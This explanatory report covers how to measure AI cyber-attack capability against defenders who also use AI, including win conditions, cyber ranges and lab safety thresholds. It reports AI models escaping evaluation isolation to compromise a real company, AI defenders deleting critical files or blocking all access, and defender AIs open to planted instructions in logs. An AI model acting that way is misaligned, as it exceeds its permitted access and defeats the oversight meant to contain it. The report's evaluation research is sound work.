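# Measuring AI attack capability against defenders who also use AI

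## Why a test against a fixed defender can mislead

Tests of AI attack capability measure how well an AI system can carry out a hostile operation, most often a break-in to a computer network. AI companies run them before releasing a model to decide what safeguards it needs, and researchers use the results when they argue about whether AI systems could gain lasting control over human institutions. Most of these tests use a fixed target, such as an old version of a program with known flaws or an unmonitored network, and next year's stronger model will face the same one. Outside the laboratory, targets change, and the people protecting them also have AI.

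Security exercises usually have an attacking team, the *red side*, and a defending team, the *blue side*. They often meet on a *cyber range*, an isolated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. A *static baseline* is a fixed target, or a defender that does not change as attacking AI improves. An *AI-assisted defender* is a person, team or automated system that uses AI to find flaws, detect intrusions or respond to them. A score against an AI-assisted defender means something different from a score against a static baseline, as the steps of a break-in show.

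### An intrusion and its defence

A typical intrusion runs roughly like this:

1. The attacker surveys the target: which machines answer from the internet, what software they run, who works there.
2. The attacker gets in, by exploiting a flaw in that software or by logging in with a stolen password.
3. Once inside, the attacker sets up a way to return and tries to gain an administrator's rights.
4. With those rights, the attacker moves from machine to machine towards something valuable.
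5. The attacker copies the data, encrypts it for ransom or shuts the system down.

The defenders' work starts earlier, with finding and patching software flaws before anyone exploits them. During the intrusion, they watch logins and network traffic for anything unusual. If they spot the attacker at step 3, they can disconnect the machine and cancel the stolen password. The attacker then has to start again from near the beginning, against a team that is now looking for them. If all of this fails, the defenders can still restore their systems from backups.

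On an unwatched network, an AI agent can try ten thousand passwords and pay only for the computing time. This affects how to read recent scores, because some of the progress comes from persistence. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had become able to work on their own for longer, which allows brute-force attacks. In these attacks, the attacker tries possibilities until one works, and a defender who counts failed logins has a good chance of noticing.

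The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write threat scenarios that name the attacker, the flaw, the techniques and the stages of the attack, and to look for the bottlenecks where AI help would make the most difference. These bottlenecks depend on the defence. For example, an attacker facing defenders who patch slowly but monitor closely will find it harder to stay hidden than to get in, and the reverse is true if the defenders patch quickly.

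### Absolute and relative capability

A test against a fixed defender measures an AI's *absolute capability*, meaning which tasks it can do. The harm that attackers cause depends on *relative capability*, meaning whether the AI can do those tasks against an opponent with comparable tools.

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, illustrates the problem. The AI developer Anthropic used it as an example in a draft framework for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. As SecurityBrief UK reported, Anthropic reasoned that a model able to find Log4Shell before its disclosure would have been very useful to an attacker, but that the same ability adds nothing now because ordinary scanners and existing models can already find the flaw.

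In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into prepared systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The later model was clearly better at those tasks, but the scores don't establish whether attackers using it would succeed more often.

A model's score on a fixed test can differ widely from the number of companies open to attack. Suppose a test contains 100 flawed programs, and each of 100 companies runs a different one. The first year's model breaks into 30 of the programs. No company has patched anything yet, so 30 companies are open to attack. A year later, a new model breaks into 75 of the programs in the test, but by then the companies have used AI to find and patch some of their flaws.

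| Situation (invented numbers) | Test score | Programs patched | Companies open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30% | none | 30 |
| Year 2, little patching | 75% | 20, at random | 60 |
| Year 2, heavy patching | 75% | 70, at random | 22 or 23 |
| Year 2, heavy patching of the flaws that AI finds | 75% | 70, all among the 75 the attacker can exploit | 5 |

If *s* is the test score and *p* is the share of programs that the companies patch at random, the success rate in the world is *s*(1 − *p*). When the score rises from *s*₁ to *s*₂, the success rate still falls as long as *p* is greater than 1 − *s*₁/*s*₂. Here that is 1 − 0.30/0.75, or 60%. The last row of the table drops the assumption of randomness. If both sides use similar models, the defender's AI may well turn up the same flaws as the attacker's, and then each patch counts for more. (The example leaves out detection and response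 altogether, so it covers only the part of defence that happens before the break-in.)

The number of open companies can also rise while the test score stays the same. Suppose the attacking model still scores 75%, but new software arrives with new flaws and the companies' staff fall behind, so the patched share drops from 70% to 40%. The number of open companies then doubles to 45. A test against a first-rate AI defender would mislead here too if most companies had never installed one, because it would understate the risk.

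### Are defenders keeping up?

There is evidence for both stories. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers and patched 61%, across 54 million lines of code (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, October 2025 update). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the autumn of 2026 as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage.

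Defenders who have an advantage do not always use it, though. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to strong models, had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It also said that defenders of critical infrastructure and open-source software were severely short of resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that operators in sectors that need high reliability find AI security tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality. Attackers do not face this constraint. In an incident that OpenAI has investigated, its own models, running with reduced safeguards during an internal cyber evaluation, got past the controls isolating them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This single case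 gives no success rate, but the victim was a live organisation, not a prepared target.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) takes the view that AI agents will help attackers more, because defensive tools search for flaws but don't predict well how attacks will unfold. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at once, and finds no significant advantage for attackers when a defence had to meet realistic conditions, such as keeping the service running, to count as successful. Counting real attacks does not resolve the disagreement, because a rise in observed attacks could come from AI assistance or simply from better detection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

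### Marginal risk

An early statement of the idea that defences belong in the measurement came out of a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed to judge such models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what people could already do with existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening on open AI, lists the framework's six steps. Applied to a hypothetical open model that finds flaws in hospital software, they go as follows:

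- Specify the threat: who attacks which hospitals, and how.
- Work out the existing risk. Criminals can already buy scanning tools and stolen passwords.
- Work out the existing defences, such as patching and network monitoring.
- Show evidence of the marginal risk: how many more break-ins would succeed because of the model?
- Assess how hard it is to defend against that extra risk. Perhaps the hospitals can run the same model first.
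- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. They attributed some of the disagreement about these models to studies covering different steps of risk assessment under different assumptions. A high score on a fixed hacking test, for example, contributes to the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, but not to the fifth, how easily defenders can counter the new risk.

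The framework's third step considers defences as they stood without the open model. The analyst accounts for adaptation only in the fifth step, by judging how defenders will respond. Contests against AI-assisted defenders can replace some of that judgement with data.

### What the laboratories' thresholds assume

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit them to specified safeguards when a model reaches one. A rising score on a test with fixed defences is good evidence that a model is nearing a cyber threshold defined against fixed defences, but much weaker evidence if the threshold is defined against improving ones.

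Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a Google DeepMind model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. This baseline is static because it doesn't change as generative AI develops. Expected harm depends on who is defending, but the definition doesn't specify which defenders the assessor should assume.

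The same document does mention improving defences in its advice on protecting a model's weights from theft. Google recommends a fairly modest level of security for models that reach the cyber threshold. It reasons partly that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could follow a theft, so stricter security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. The threshold therefore uses a baseline from before generative AI, while the security level relies on defences that may not be in place yet. If hospitals and water companies adopt those defences slowly, the case for modest security gets weaker.

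Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many well-protected systems" without a human directing the individual steps.

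This standard includes a defender, which makes it more demanding than a test on an unwatched network. But it doesn't specify which year's defences count as "well-protected". If assessors update their idea of good protection every year, the threshold gets harder to reach as defences improve, but if they keep their original idea, the threshold is a static baseline. The wording may also change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

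Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. The table of thresholds in version 3.4, in force since July, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. *Claude Mythos the System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggested that leaving out cyber had been a mistake. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which sorts models into tiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports the cyber test results in their own chapter, apart from the scaling-policy evaluations. One of the four capability tests in that chapter, Firefox 147, is named after a single release of a web browser.

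The clearest baseline in any of these documents is in the part of Anthropic's policy on novel biological and chemical weapons. It compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Readers can object to the choice of year, but they know which year it is. A cyber threshold could also state the year of the defences it assumes.

The policy also uses the phrase "marginal risk", but in a different sense from Kapoor's. In a marginal risk analysis, Anthropic argues that its own systems add relatively little danger given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. On that reading, a model no more dangerous than competing models adds little risk, even if no defence can stop any of them.

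### The case for static baselines

Fixed tests are easier to run than live contests, which need a defending side, a cyber range and people to run them. A laboratory can run an automated fixed test on every new version of a model, and Google's framework relies on this. It provides for light-weight evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that an updated model is still below a capability threshold. It also provides for alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the capability threshold itself.

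Fixed tests also allow comparisons over time. Anthropic could report that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations because both models were measured on the same tasks. If the tests had included a defender that improved between the two releases, an unchanged win rate could have meant either that neither side had improved or that both had.

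Tests against a fixed defender can also give early warning. An AI will usually succeed at an attack on an unwatched network before it can succeed at the same attack while a competent team is watching, which leaves time to prepare. A low score is also more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot break into the network when nobody is defending it is unlikely to do so when somebody is. This inference holds only if the testers got the model to perform about as well as it can and the defender's tools do not open a new way in. The second condition can fail when defenders use AI, since an AI that reads network records might follow instructions that an attacker has planted in them.

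A model that scores high on the fixed test could have almost any success rate against a defender who responds to its attacks. It therefore makes sense to run the fixed test on every model, and to add a test against a responding defender when the fixed score is too high to rule out success against one.

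## Stating the question and defining what counts as a win

Whether a model can break into a company's network depends on who is defending it, what each side can spend and how long the attack may last. A test designer has to settle these before the first run. The designer also needs a *win condition*, the rule for deciding whether the attacker or the defender succeeded in a run.

### The quantity to measure

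The test should estimate a conditional probability:

P(attacker wins | attacker, defender, environment, budgets, time limit)

- The attacker is a model together with its tools, its instructions and any people helping it.
- The defender is a model or a team, with its own tools and its permissions on the network.
- The environment is the network itself, including its flaws and the protections already in place.
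- The budgets are what each side may spend on computing, staff and preparation.
- The time limit is when the testers stop the run.

A complete result, with invented numbers, might be that an AI agent with $500 of computing and eight hours has a 30% chance of gaining administrator rights on a 30-machine office network while two analysts with an AI monitoring tool defend it. If any part is missing, readers will make their own assumptions about it, which may differ.

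Describing an attacker takes more than naming its model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) started from one core model and improved the agent built on it in five ways. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, cite this work as evidence that attackers can improve an agent by over 40% within a fixed computing budget. Defenders vary as well. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that assessments now probably need active defenders, but warn that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

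The time limit and the environment are easier to overlook. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 through two professional training exercises, with and without an AI defender. In one exercise, which modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over 16 machines when nobody was defending and none against either of two AI defenders. But the undefended attack lasted about 48 hours, while the researchers stopped the defended runs after 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes because the attacker had stalled. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker took over only 3 machines, so the comparison over roughly equal time is 3 machines against none.

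The defenders may not have caused even that difference. In the shorter defended run, the defending model, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure mainly to strong passwords and login limits that were in place before the defender started.

### Old and new AI on each side

Suppose that a laboratory has last year's AI and this year's AI, and can give either one to the attacker or the defender. It keeps the network, budgets, time limit and win condition the same throughout. The attacker's success rates come out like this:

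| Invented numbers | Old defending AI | New defending AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacking AI | 40% | 15% |
| New attacking AI | 80% | 45% |

The table answers three questions that people often run together:

- **What does better AI add to attack?** It adds 40 percentage points against the old defender (from 40% to 80%) and 30 points against the new one (from 15% to 45%).
- **What does better AI add to defence?** It prevents 25 successes in every 100 attempts by the old attacker, and 35 in every 100 by the new one.
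- **What happens when both sides improve?** The attacker's success rate rises by 5 points, from 40% to 45%.

So the attacker gains 40 points if only the attacker improves and 5 points if both sides improve. A company could truthfully report either number. The 40-point gain would matter to a hospital that hasn't updated its defences, and the 5-point gain to a bank that has.

All four combinations are needed, even though running them is expensive. The 40% shows whether 45% is a rise or a fall, and the 80% shows how much the new defending AI helps against the new attacker. Last year's attacker against this year's defender is the least worrying combination, but without its 15% there is no way to find out what the new attacking AI adds against a defender who has kept up.

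The other three results don't determine the fourth. Starting at 40%, adding the attacker's 40 points and subtracting the defender's 25 gives 55%, which is 10 points too high. This could happen if the new defending AI patches the very flaws that the new attacking AI is good at finding. The error could also go the other way, for example if the new attacker has learned to trick the defender's AI. (Percentage points are also a crude unit near 0% and 100%, and testers may want to convert win rates to another scale before they compare gains.)

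Existing studies fill in only part of such a table. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a single attacking model against no defender and two AI defenders, which gives one row. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides field evidence on defence from the large US technology firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Their disclosures of software flaws more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian firms without access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Because Anthropic restricted the model's release, most attackers presumably didn't have it, so the closest comparison in the table is between 40% and 15%.

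However, disclosing a flaw does not necessarily prevent an attack. Mosk also found that outside researchers reported about half as many flaws in these firms' code, so the firms may have found some flaws that outsiders would otherwise have found.

It may be hard to improve only attack or only defence for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities can also help attackers, so work on defence can shift the balance in unpredictable ways. A laboratory that releases such a tool for defenders should therefore also look at the combination of new attack and new defence.

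### Choosing a win condition

The same match can count as a win for either side, depending on the rule. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' other exercise, which modeled a technology company's network, Claude Opus 4.6 both attacked and defended. The defender changed the passwords for the company's accounts and blocked the attacker's address, but it left the default password on the monitoring software. The attacker logged in there, found the defender's password-changing commands in the records and read a new administrator password from them. It used that password to copy the stored credentials of every account on the network.

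| Win condition | Rule | Outcome of this match |
|---|---|---|
| First access | The attacker wins by getting into any machine | Attacker won |
| Reaching a target | The attacker wins by taking control of the company's accounts | Attacker won |
| Undetected success | The attacker wins by reaching the target before the defender notices | Attacker lost: the defender noticed after about two hours |
| Lasting control | The attacker wins by keeping access for a set time while the defender tries to remove it | Not measured |
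| Working defence | The defender wins by stopping the attack while services keep running | Defender lost: the attack succeeded |

The researchers counted machines taken over, and by that measure the defender helped somewhat. The attacker took over 6 machines, compared with 11 when nobody was defending. The campaign also took 12 hours 9 minutes instead of 4 hours 11 minutes. But the attacker had the credentials after about four and a half hours, so someone worried about stolen passwords would learn little from either figure.

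First access is easy to check, and it happens often enough to give usable statistics in a small study. But many attackers who get in never reach anything valuable. Reaching a target is closer to harm, provided the target is something a real attacker would want.

Undetected success matters most for spying, where discovery defeats the purpose. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to work quietly, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that it set off thousands of alerts. They think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a stealthier opponent.

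Lasting control is the hardest of these conditions to test. It is also the most relevant to a takeover, because people can often recover from an intruder they can remove. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can install themselves on a system and stay there. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-pro passed the first of the benchmark's six levels in 70% of cases and the sixth in 40.9%. It had three attempts at each task, which is more than it might get against a defender who responded to the first failure. A contest with a live defender would also need a rule for how long the attacker must stay, since an hour might be enough to steal a database, but control over an institution would have to last through weeks of attempts to end it.

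The defender's win condition needs as much care, because a defender can stop an attacker by cutting off access for everyone. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes a simulated network of 30 machines in which the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags when nobody was defending. Two of the defensive strategies cut this to zero, which the researchers recorded as 100% success, but they did so by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable. At a real company, this would also have locked out customers and staff.

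*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can distort a result. The researchers gave AI agents a pharmacy management program with 10 known vulnerabilities. They compared the rate of true fixes, which leave the service working, with the rate at which attacks failed for any reason, including because the defender had deleted a critical file. The gap between the two rates was as high as 60 percentage points in a comparison system where the agents cooperated. It was zero when an attacking agent tested the program in each round and reported what it had exploited, and by the fifth round the defender was stopping 90% of the attacks. The researchers attribute this to the reports, which gave the defender something specific to repair.

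If the attacker fails and the service goes down, neither side has got what it wanted. It is therefore better to record the attack's outcome and the state of the service separately than to count every run as a win for one side.

### A contest between AI agents

*Cybersecurity AI*, the 2025 study by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, shows most clearly how much the defender's win condition can change a conclusion. They held 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had full administrator access to their machines, while the attacking agents started with only an address.

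With two teams per match, the study covers 46 attacks and 46 defences:

| Outcome | Count out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained first access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker gained full administrator control and captured the flag there | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender patched, kept the service fully available and let nobody in | 7 | 15.2% |

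If patching a flaw counts as a win, the defenders did almost twice as well as the attackers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). But 14 of the 25 defenders that patched something failed to keep the service fully available, and some of those had changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Of the 11 that kept everything running, 4 still had an intruder. If a win also requires full availability, or both full availability and no intruder, the defenders' success rate was lower than the attackers' rate of first access, but not significantly.

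The data are too limited to establish the near-parity that the researchers describe. For defence that keeps the service available, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 13.6-point lead for the defenders to a 22.3-point lead for the attackers.

The success rates also measure different tasks and don't add up to 100%, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. The attackers failed to get into 33 machines, but only 7 of these count as completely defended. On the other 26, the defender had patched nothing or had not kept the service fully available. *Cybersecurity AI* acknowledges that a failed attack could mean a good defence, a botched exploit or an agent that did very little. Attacking the same machines with no defender present would have helped to separate these explanations.

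The study covers one cell of the two-by-two table, with the same model on both sides, so it can't show whether a better model would help attackers more than defenders. The short matches probably hindered attacks that need several steps, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

Two of the seven researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work at Alias Robotics, the security company that developed the agent software used in the matches. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt such tools. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes from the same company and uses the same software. These ties are a reason to read the claims closely, but not to dismiss the measurements, which the study reports match by match. The longer version of the study calls its results a "counterpoint" to the idea that AI favours attackers, while the shorter conference version of *Cybersecurity AI* says results from the same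 23 matches "decisively challenge" it.

### Scoring attack, security and availability together

DARPA faced many of these problems when it organised the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament for fully automated systems. Seven systems played the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, lists 96 rounds over about nine hours. The winner was Mayhem, which DARPA (2016) credits to the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure.

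Each system ran its own copies of a set of programs with hidden flaws. It could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with patched versions. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. In each round, a system's score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the patched program failed its tests or used noticeably more memory or computing time than the original. Security was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked the program in that round and 1 if one had. Evaluation, which measured attack, started at 1 and rose to 2 if the system's own attacks worked against every rival. The designers multiplied the three terms so that no system could win by excelling at only one of them.

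An earlier qualifying event used the same formula, but with a different security term. There the organisers attacked every program themselves, using known flaws, and a system that blocked none of these attacks scored zero. In the final, the attacks came only from the rivals. Price and colleagues give the scores for some simple strategies, assuming perfect availability:

| Strategy | Qualifying event | Final, against one idle opponent |
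|---|---|---|
| Attack and patch | 4 | 4 |
| Patch only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

In the final, leaving a program unpatched was better than patching it until somebody attacked, because a system that replaced a program got zero availability, and so zero points, for that program in that round. Leaving aside the points for attacking, a program in play for *n* rounds scores 2*n* − *k* if it is unpatched and rivals successfully attack it in *k* of those rounds. With a perfect patch, it scores 2(*n* − 1). Patching therefore raises the score only if it prevents more than two rounds of successful attacks. Rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so most patches lost points.

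The competitors adapted to these incentives. Some teams put off patching and avoided patching the same program twice. Since failed attacks carried no penalty, a few systems attacked even when they had no working exploit, and one guessed a secret value at random and was right once. One team added endless loops to its attacks, which could slow the victim's other programs and lower their availability scores. Another planted a decoy flaw in its patched programs. Rivals could find it easily but could not reach it on the competition hardware, and several wasted attacks on it.

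Some of this is realistic, since real companies put off patches to avoid downtime and real defenders set decoys. But the scoring also made it hard to tell a good defender from a lucky one. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated from the published score data that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points. Mayhem won with 270,042, although it had done nothing for about the last 30 rounds, and the runner-up had 262,036. The idle machine would have come third and won $750,000. Its estimated score is probably somewhat too high, because an attack that failed against every patched rival might have worked on an unpatched machine.

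fuzyll still considers the game well designed, and thinks the result reflects how hard the task was for the systems of 2016. That is plausible, since stronger attackers would have exploited more of the programs and an idle machine would have lost more points. But it also means that a system's security score depended on how good its rivals were at attacking. A contest between today's AI agents would have the same weakness if all the attacks came from the players. The organisers can reduce it by launching some known attacks of their own, as DARPA did in the qualifying event.

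Price and colleagues also recommend testing the scoring rule before the contest by working out what players who only attack, only defend or do nothing would score. If the idle player does well, the rule needs changing.

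## Choosing the test environment

After choosing a win condition, testers have to decide where the attack will take place. They have four main options, which differ greatly in realism and price:

| Setting | What it represents well | What it leaves out | Cost of a run | Feasible number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator: a program that models a network and both sides' moves | Long series of decisions under controlled conditions | Real software, and any move the programmers did not think of | A little computing time | Thousands |
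| Emulated cyber range: real software on virtual machines | The technical work of an intrusion | Usually ordinary users, and often defenders | About $1 to $85 in AI fees without a defender, plus the cost of building the range | Tens |
| Attack-defence contest: teams compete under common rules | Opponents who react to each other | The slow pace and long history of a real network | From 15 minutes of computing to days of work by thousands of people | Dozens of short matches, or one large exercise a year |
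| Live network | Real users, real software and years of accumulated mistakes | Destructive attacks, and often the normal response to an intruder | Hundreds of dollars in AI fees, plus staff to supervise | A few |

Testers can use the settings that take fewer resources to compare many versions of an agent, and the more resource-intensive ones to check whether the differences hold up on real systems. But in much of the published work, in both kinds of setting, only the attacker or only the defender can adapt.

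### Simulators and the CAGE Challenges

The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership between five English-speaking countries, runs the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions in automated defence. They use CybORG, an open-source simulator that turns an intrusion into a step-by-step game. The attacker picks actions such as scanning a machine or trying to take it over. The defender sees only part of what has happened and picks a response, such as restoring a machine from a clean copy or setting up a decoy. In the fourth challenge, the defenders lose points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker does damage.

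The organisers write the attackers for each scenario and the entrants build the defender (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). Entrants have mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays the game many times and shifts towards the actions that score well. More recently, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) added language models to the defending team.

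The attackers are much simpler. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the attacker in the second challenge had to follow one of three fixed strategies, one of which was to do nothing. Against the other two, the organisers' learned defender lost about 95 points in total, while a defender that did nothing lost 3,112.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the two main published defenders from the fourth challenge, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against a harsher scripted attacker they wrote. It had the same techniques as the standard attacker, but it gained administrator rights faster, explored less, and kept returning to machines it already controlled to disrupt them. It still did not study its opponent. Over 100 games of 500 steps each, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's from 136 to 843. Both defenders lost about six times as much as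 before, though H-MARL stayed ahead.

The scores also have problems. A team loses a point for ordering a machine restored, even if the simulator discards the order because the defending agent is busy. The challenge's reward tables don't list this penalty, yet it made up 41% of KEEP's loss in the standard setting. Chance alone could make the scores of two identical copies of a defender differ by up to 14.9 points on the same scenarios, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the leaderboard. Testers can reduce this noise by repeating the evaluation with different random choices, which takes little compute in a simulator. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, a full training run took 2,000 updates of five games each, or 10,000 games.

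Running a simulator more times does not help with moves that it lacks. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 read a password from the defender's monitoring records in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. A simulator would allow that move only if its programmers had thought of it. CybORG's developers also have an emulated version, which *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) describes as a way to check trained agents on virtual machines, but it is closed-source. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to real intrusions.

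### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most extensive results on emulated ranges. Its main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

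The results below come from AISI and a joint assessment with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each run could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), unless the table lists a smaller limit.

| Model | Date | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (10 million tokens) | August 2024 | 1.7 | None |
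| Claude Opus 4.6 (10 million tokens) | February 2026 | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

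AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers the results at 10 million tokens. It also covers a second range, "Cooling Tower", with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of early 2026 averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on this range. By May, the later version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

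The runs are fairly cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, and more would be useful, because a difference between 3 and 6 successes out of 10 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.37 by Fisher's exact test). The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of successes, because it gives more credit to a run that fails at step 30 than to one that fails at step 5.

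UK AISI / CAISI (2026) list the main differences between "The Last Ones" and a real network: the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, it does not penalise actions that would trigger an alert, and its designers built in a path to the target. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also expected ranges without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart. Three months later the strongest models were averaging 28.5 of the 32 steps, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

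AISI has known about the gap since at least February 2025, when Ghanem, in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised capture-the-flag exercises for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. In April 2026 the institute said that future ranges would include monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response. By 26 October, no post on AISI's blog had announced results from such a range.

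AISI's ranges and the CAGE Challenges therefore have opposite gaps. At AISI, a capable AI attacks a network that nobody defends, so the results probably overstate how well it would do in practice. In CAGE, a defender trains for thousands of games against an attacker that doesn't learn, so the results probably overstate the defence. Finding out how the AISI attacker would do against the CAGE defender requires running them against each other on a network where both can act, because the answer can't be worked out by combining the two sets of results.

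### Emulated ranges with an AI defender

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 matches between an AI attacker and an AI defender on two professional cyber ranges, one modelling a company and the other a military organisation. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender, either the same model or alias2-mini, had working monitoring software and a 30-minute head start. Each match lasted about six hours in all.

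The attackers won all 10 matches on the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, all 10 matches ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The choice of defending model or hacking group did not change who won.

AI defenders might seem useless if tested only on the company network, and very good if tested only on the military one. The study has 20 matches but only two networks, so it gives little evidence of how a third network would fare. It also has no undefended matches for comparison. The military network might have survived six hours without any defender, since the 48-hour undefended attack in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was also on a military-grade range. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer matches would not have changed the outcomes, because the attackers had run out of new things to try and were repeating the same scans.

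The matches show why running real software is worthwhile. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the company network, the attacker took control of the defender's tool for managing machines and used it to direct the attack. Neither an undefended range nor a typical simulator would reveal this risk of adding defensive tools.

### Contests and Locked Shields

Contests let both sides react, but the small ones use very simple networks, such as the single machine per team in the Hack The Box matches. Locked Shields is much larger and more complex. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised it every year since 2010. In this live-fire exercise, human blue teams defend working systems while a red team attacks them in real time.

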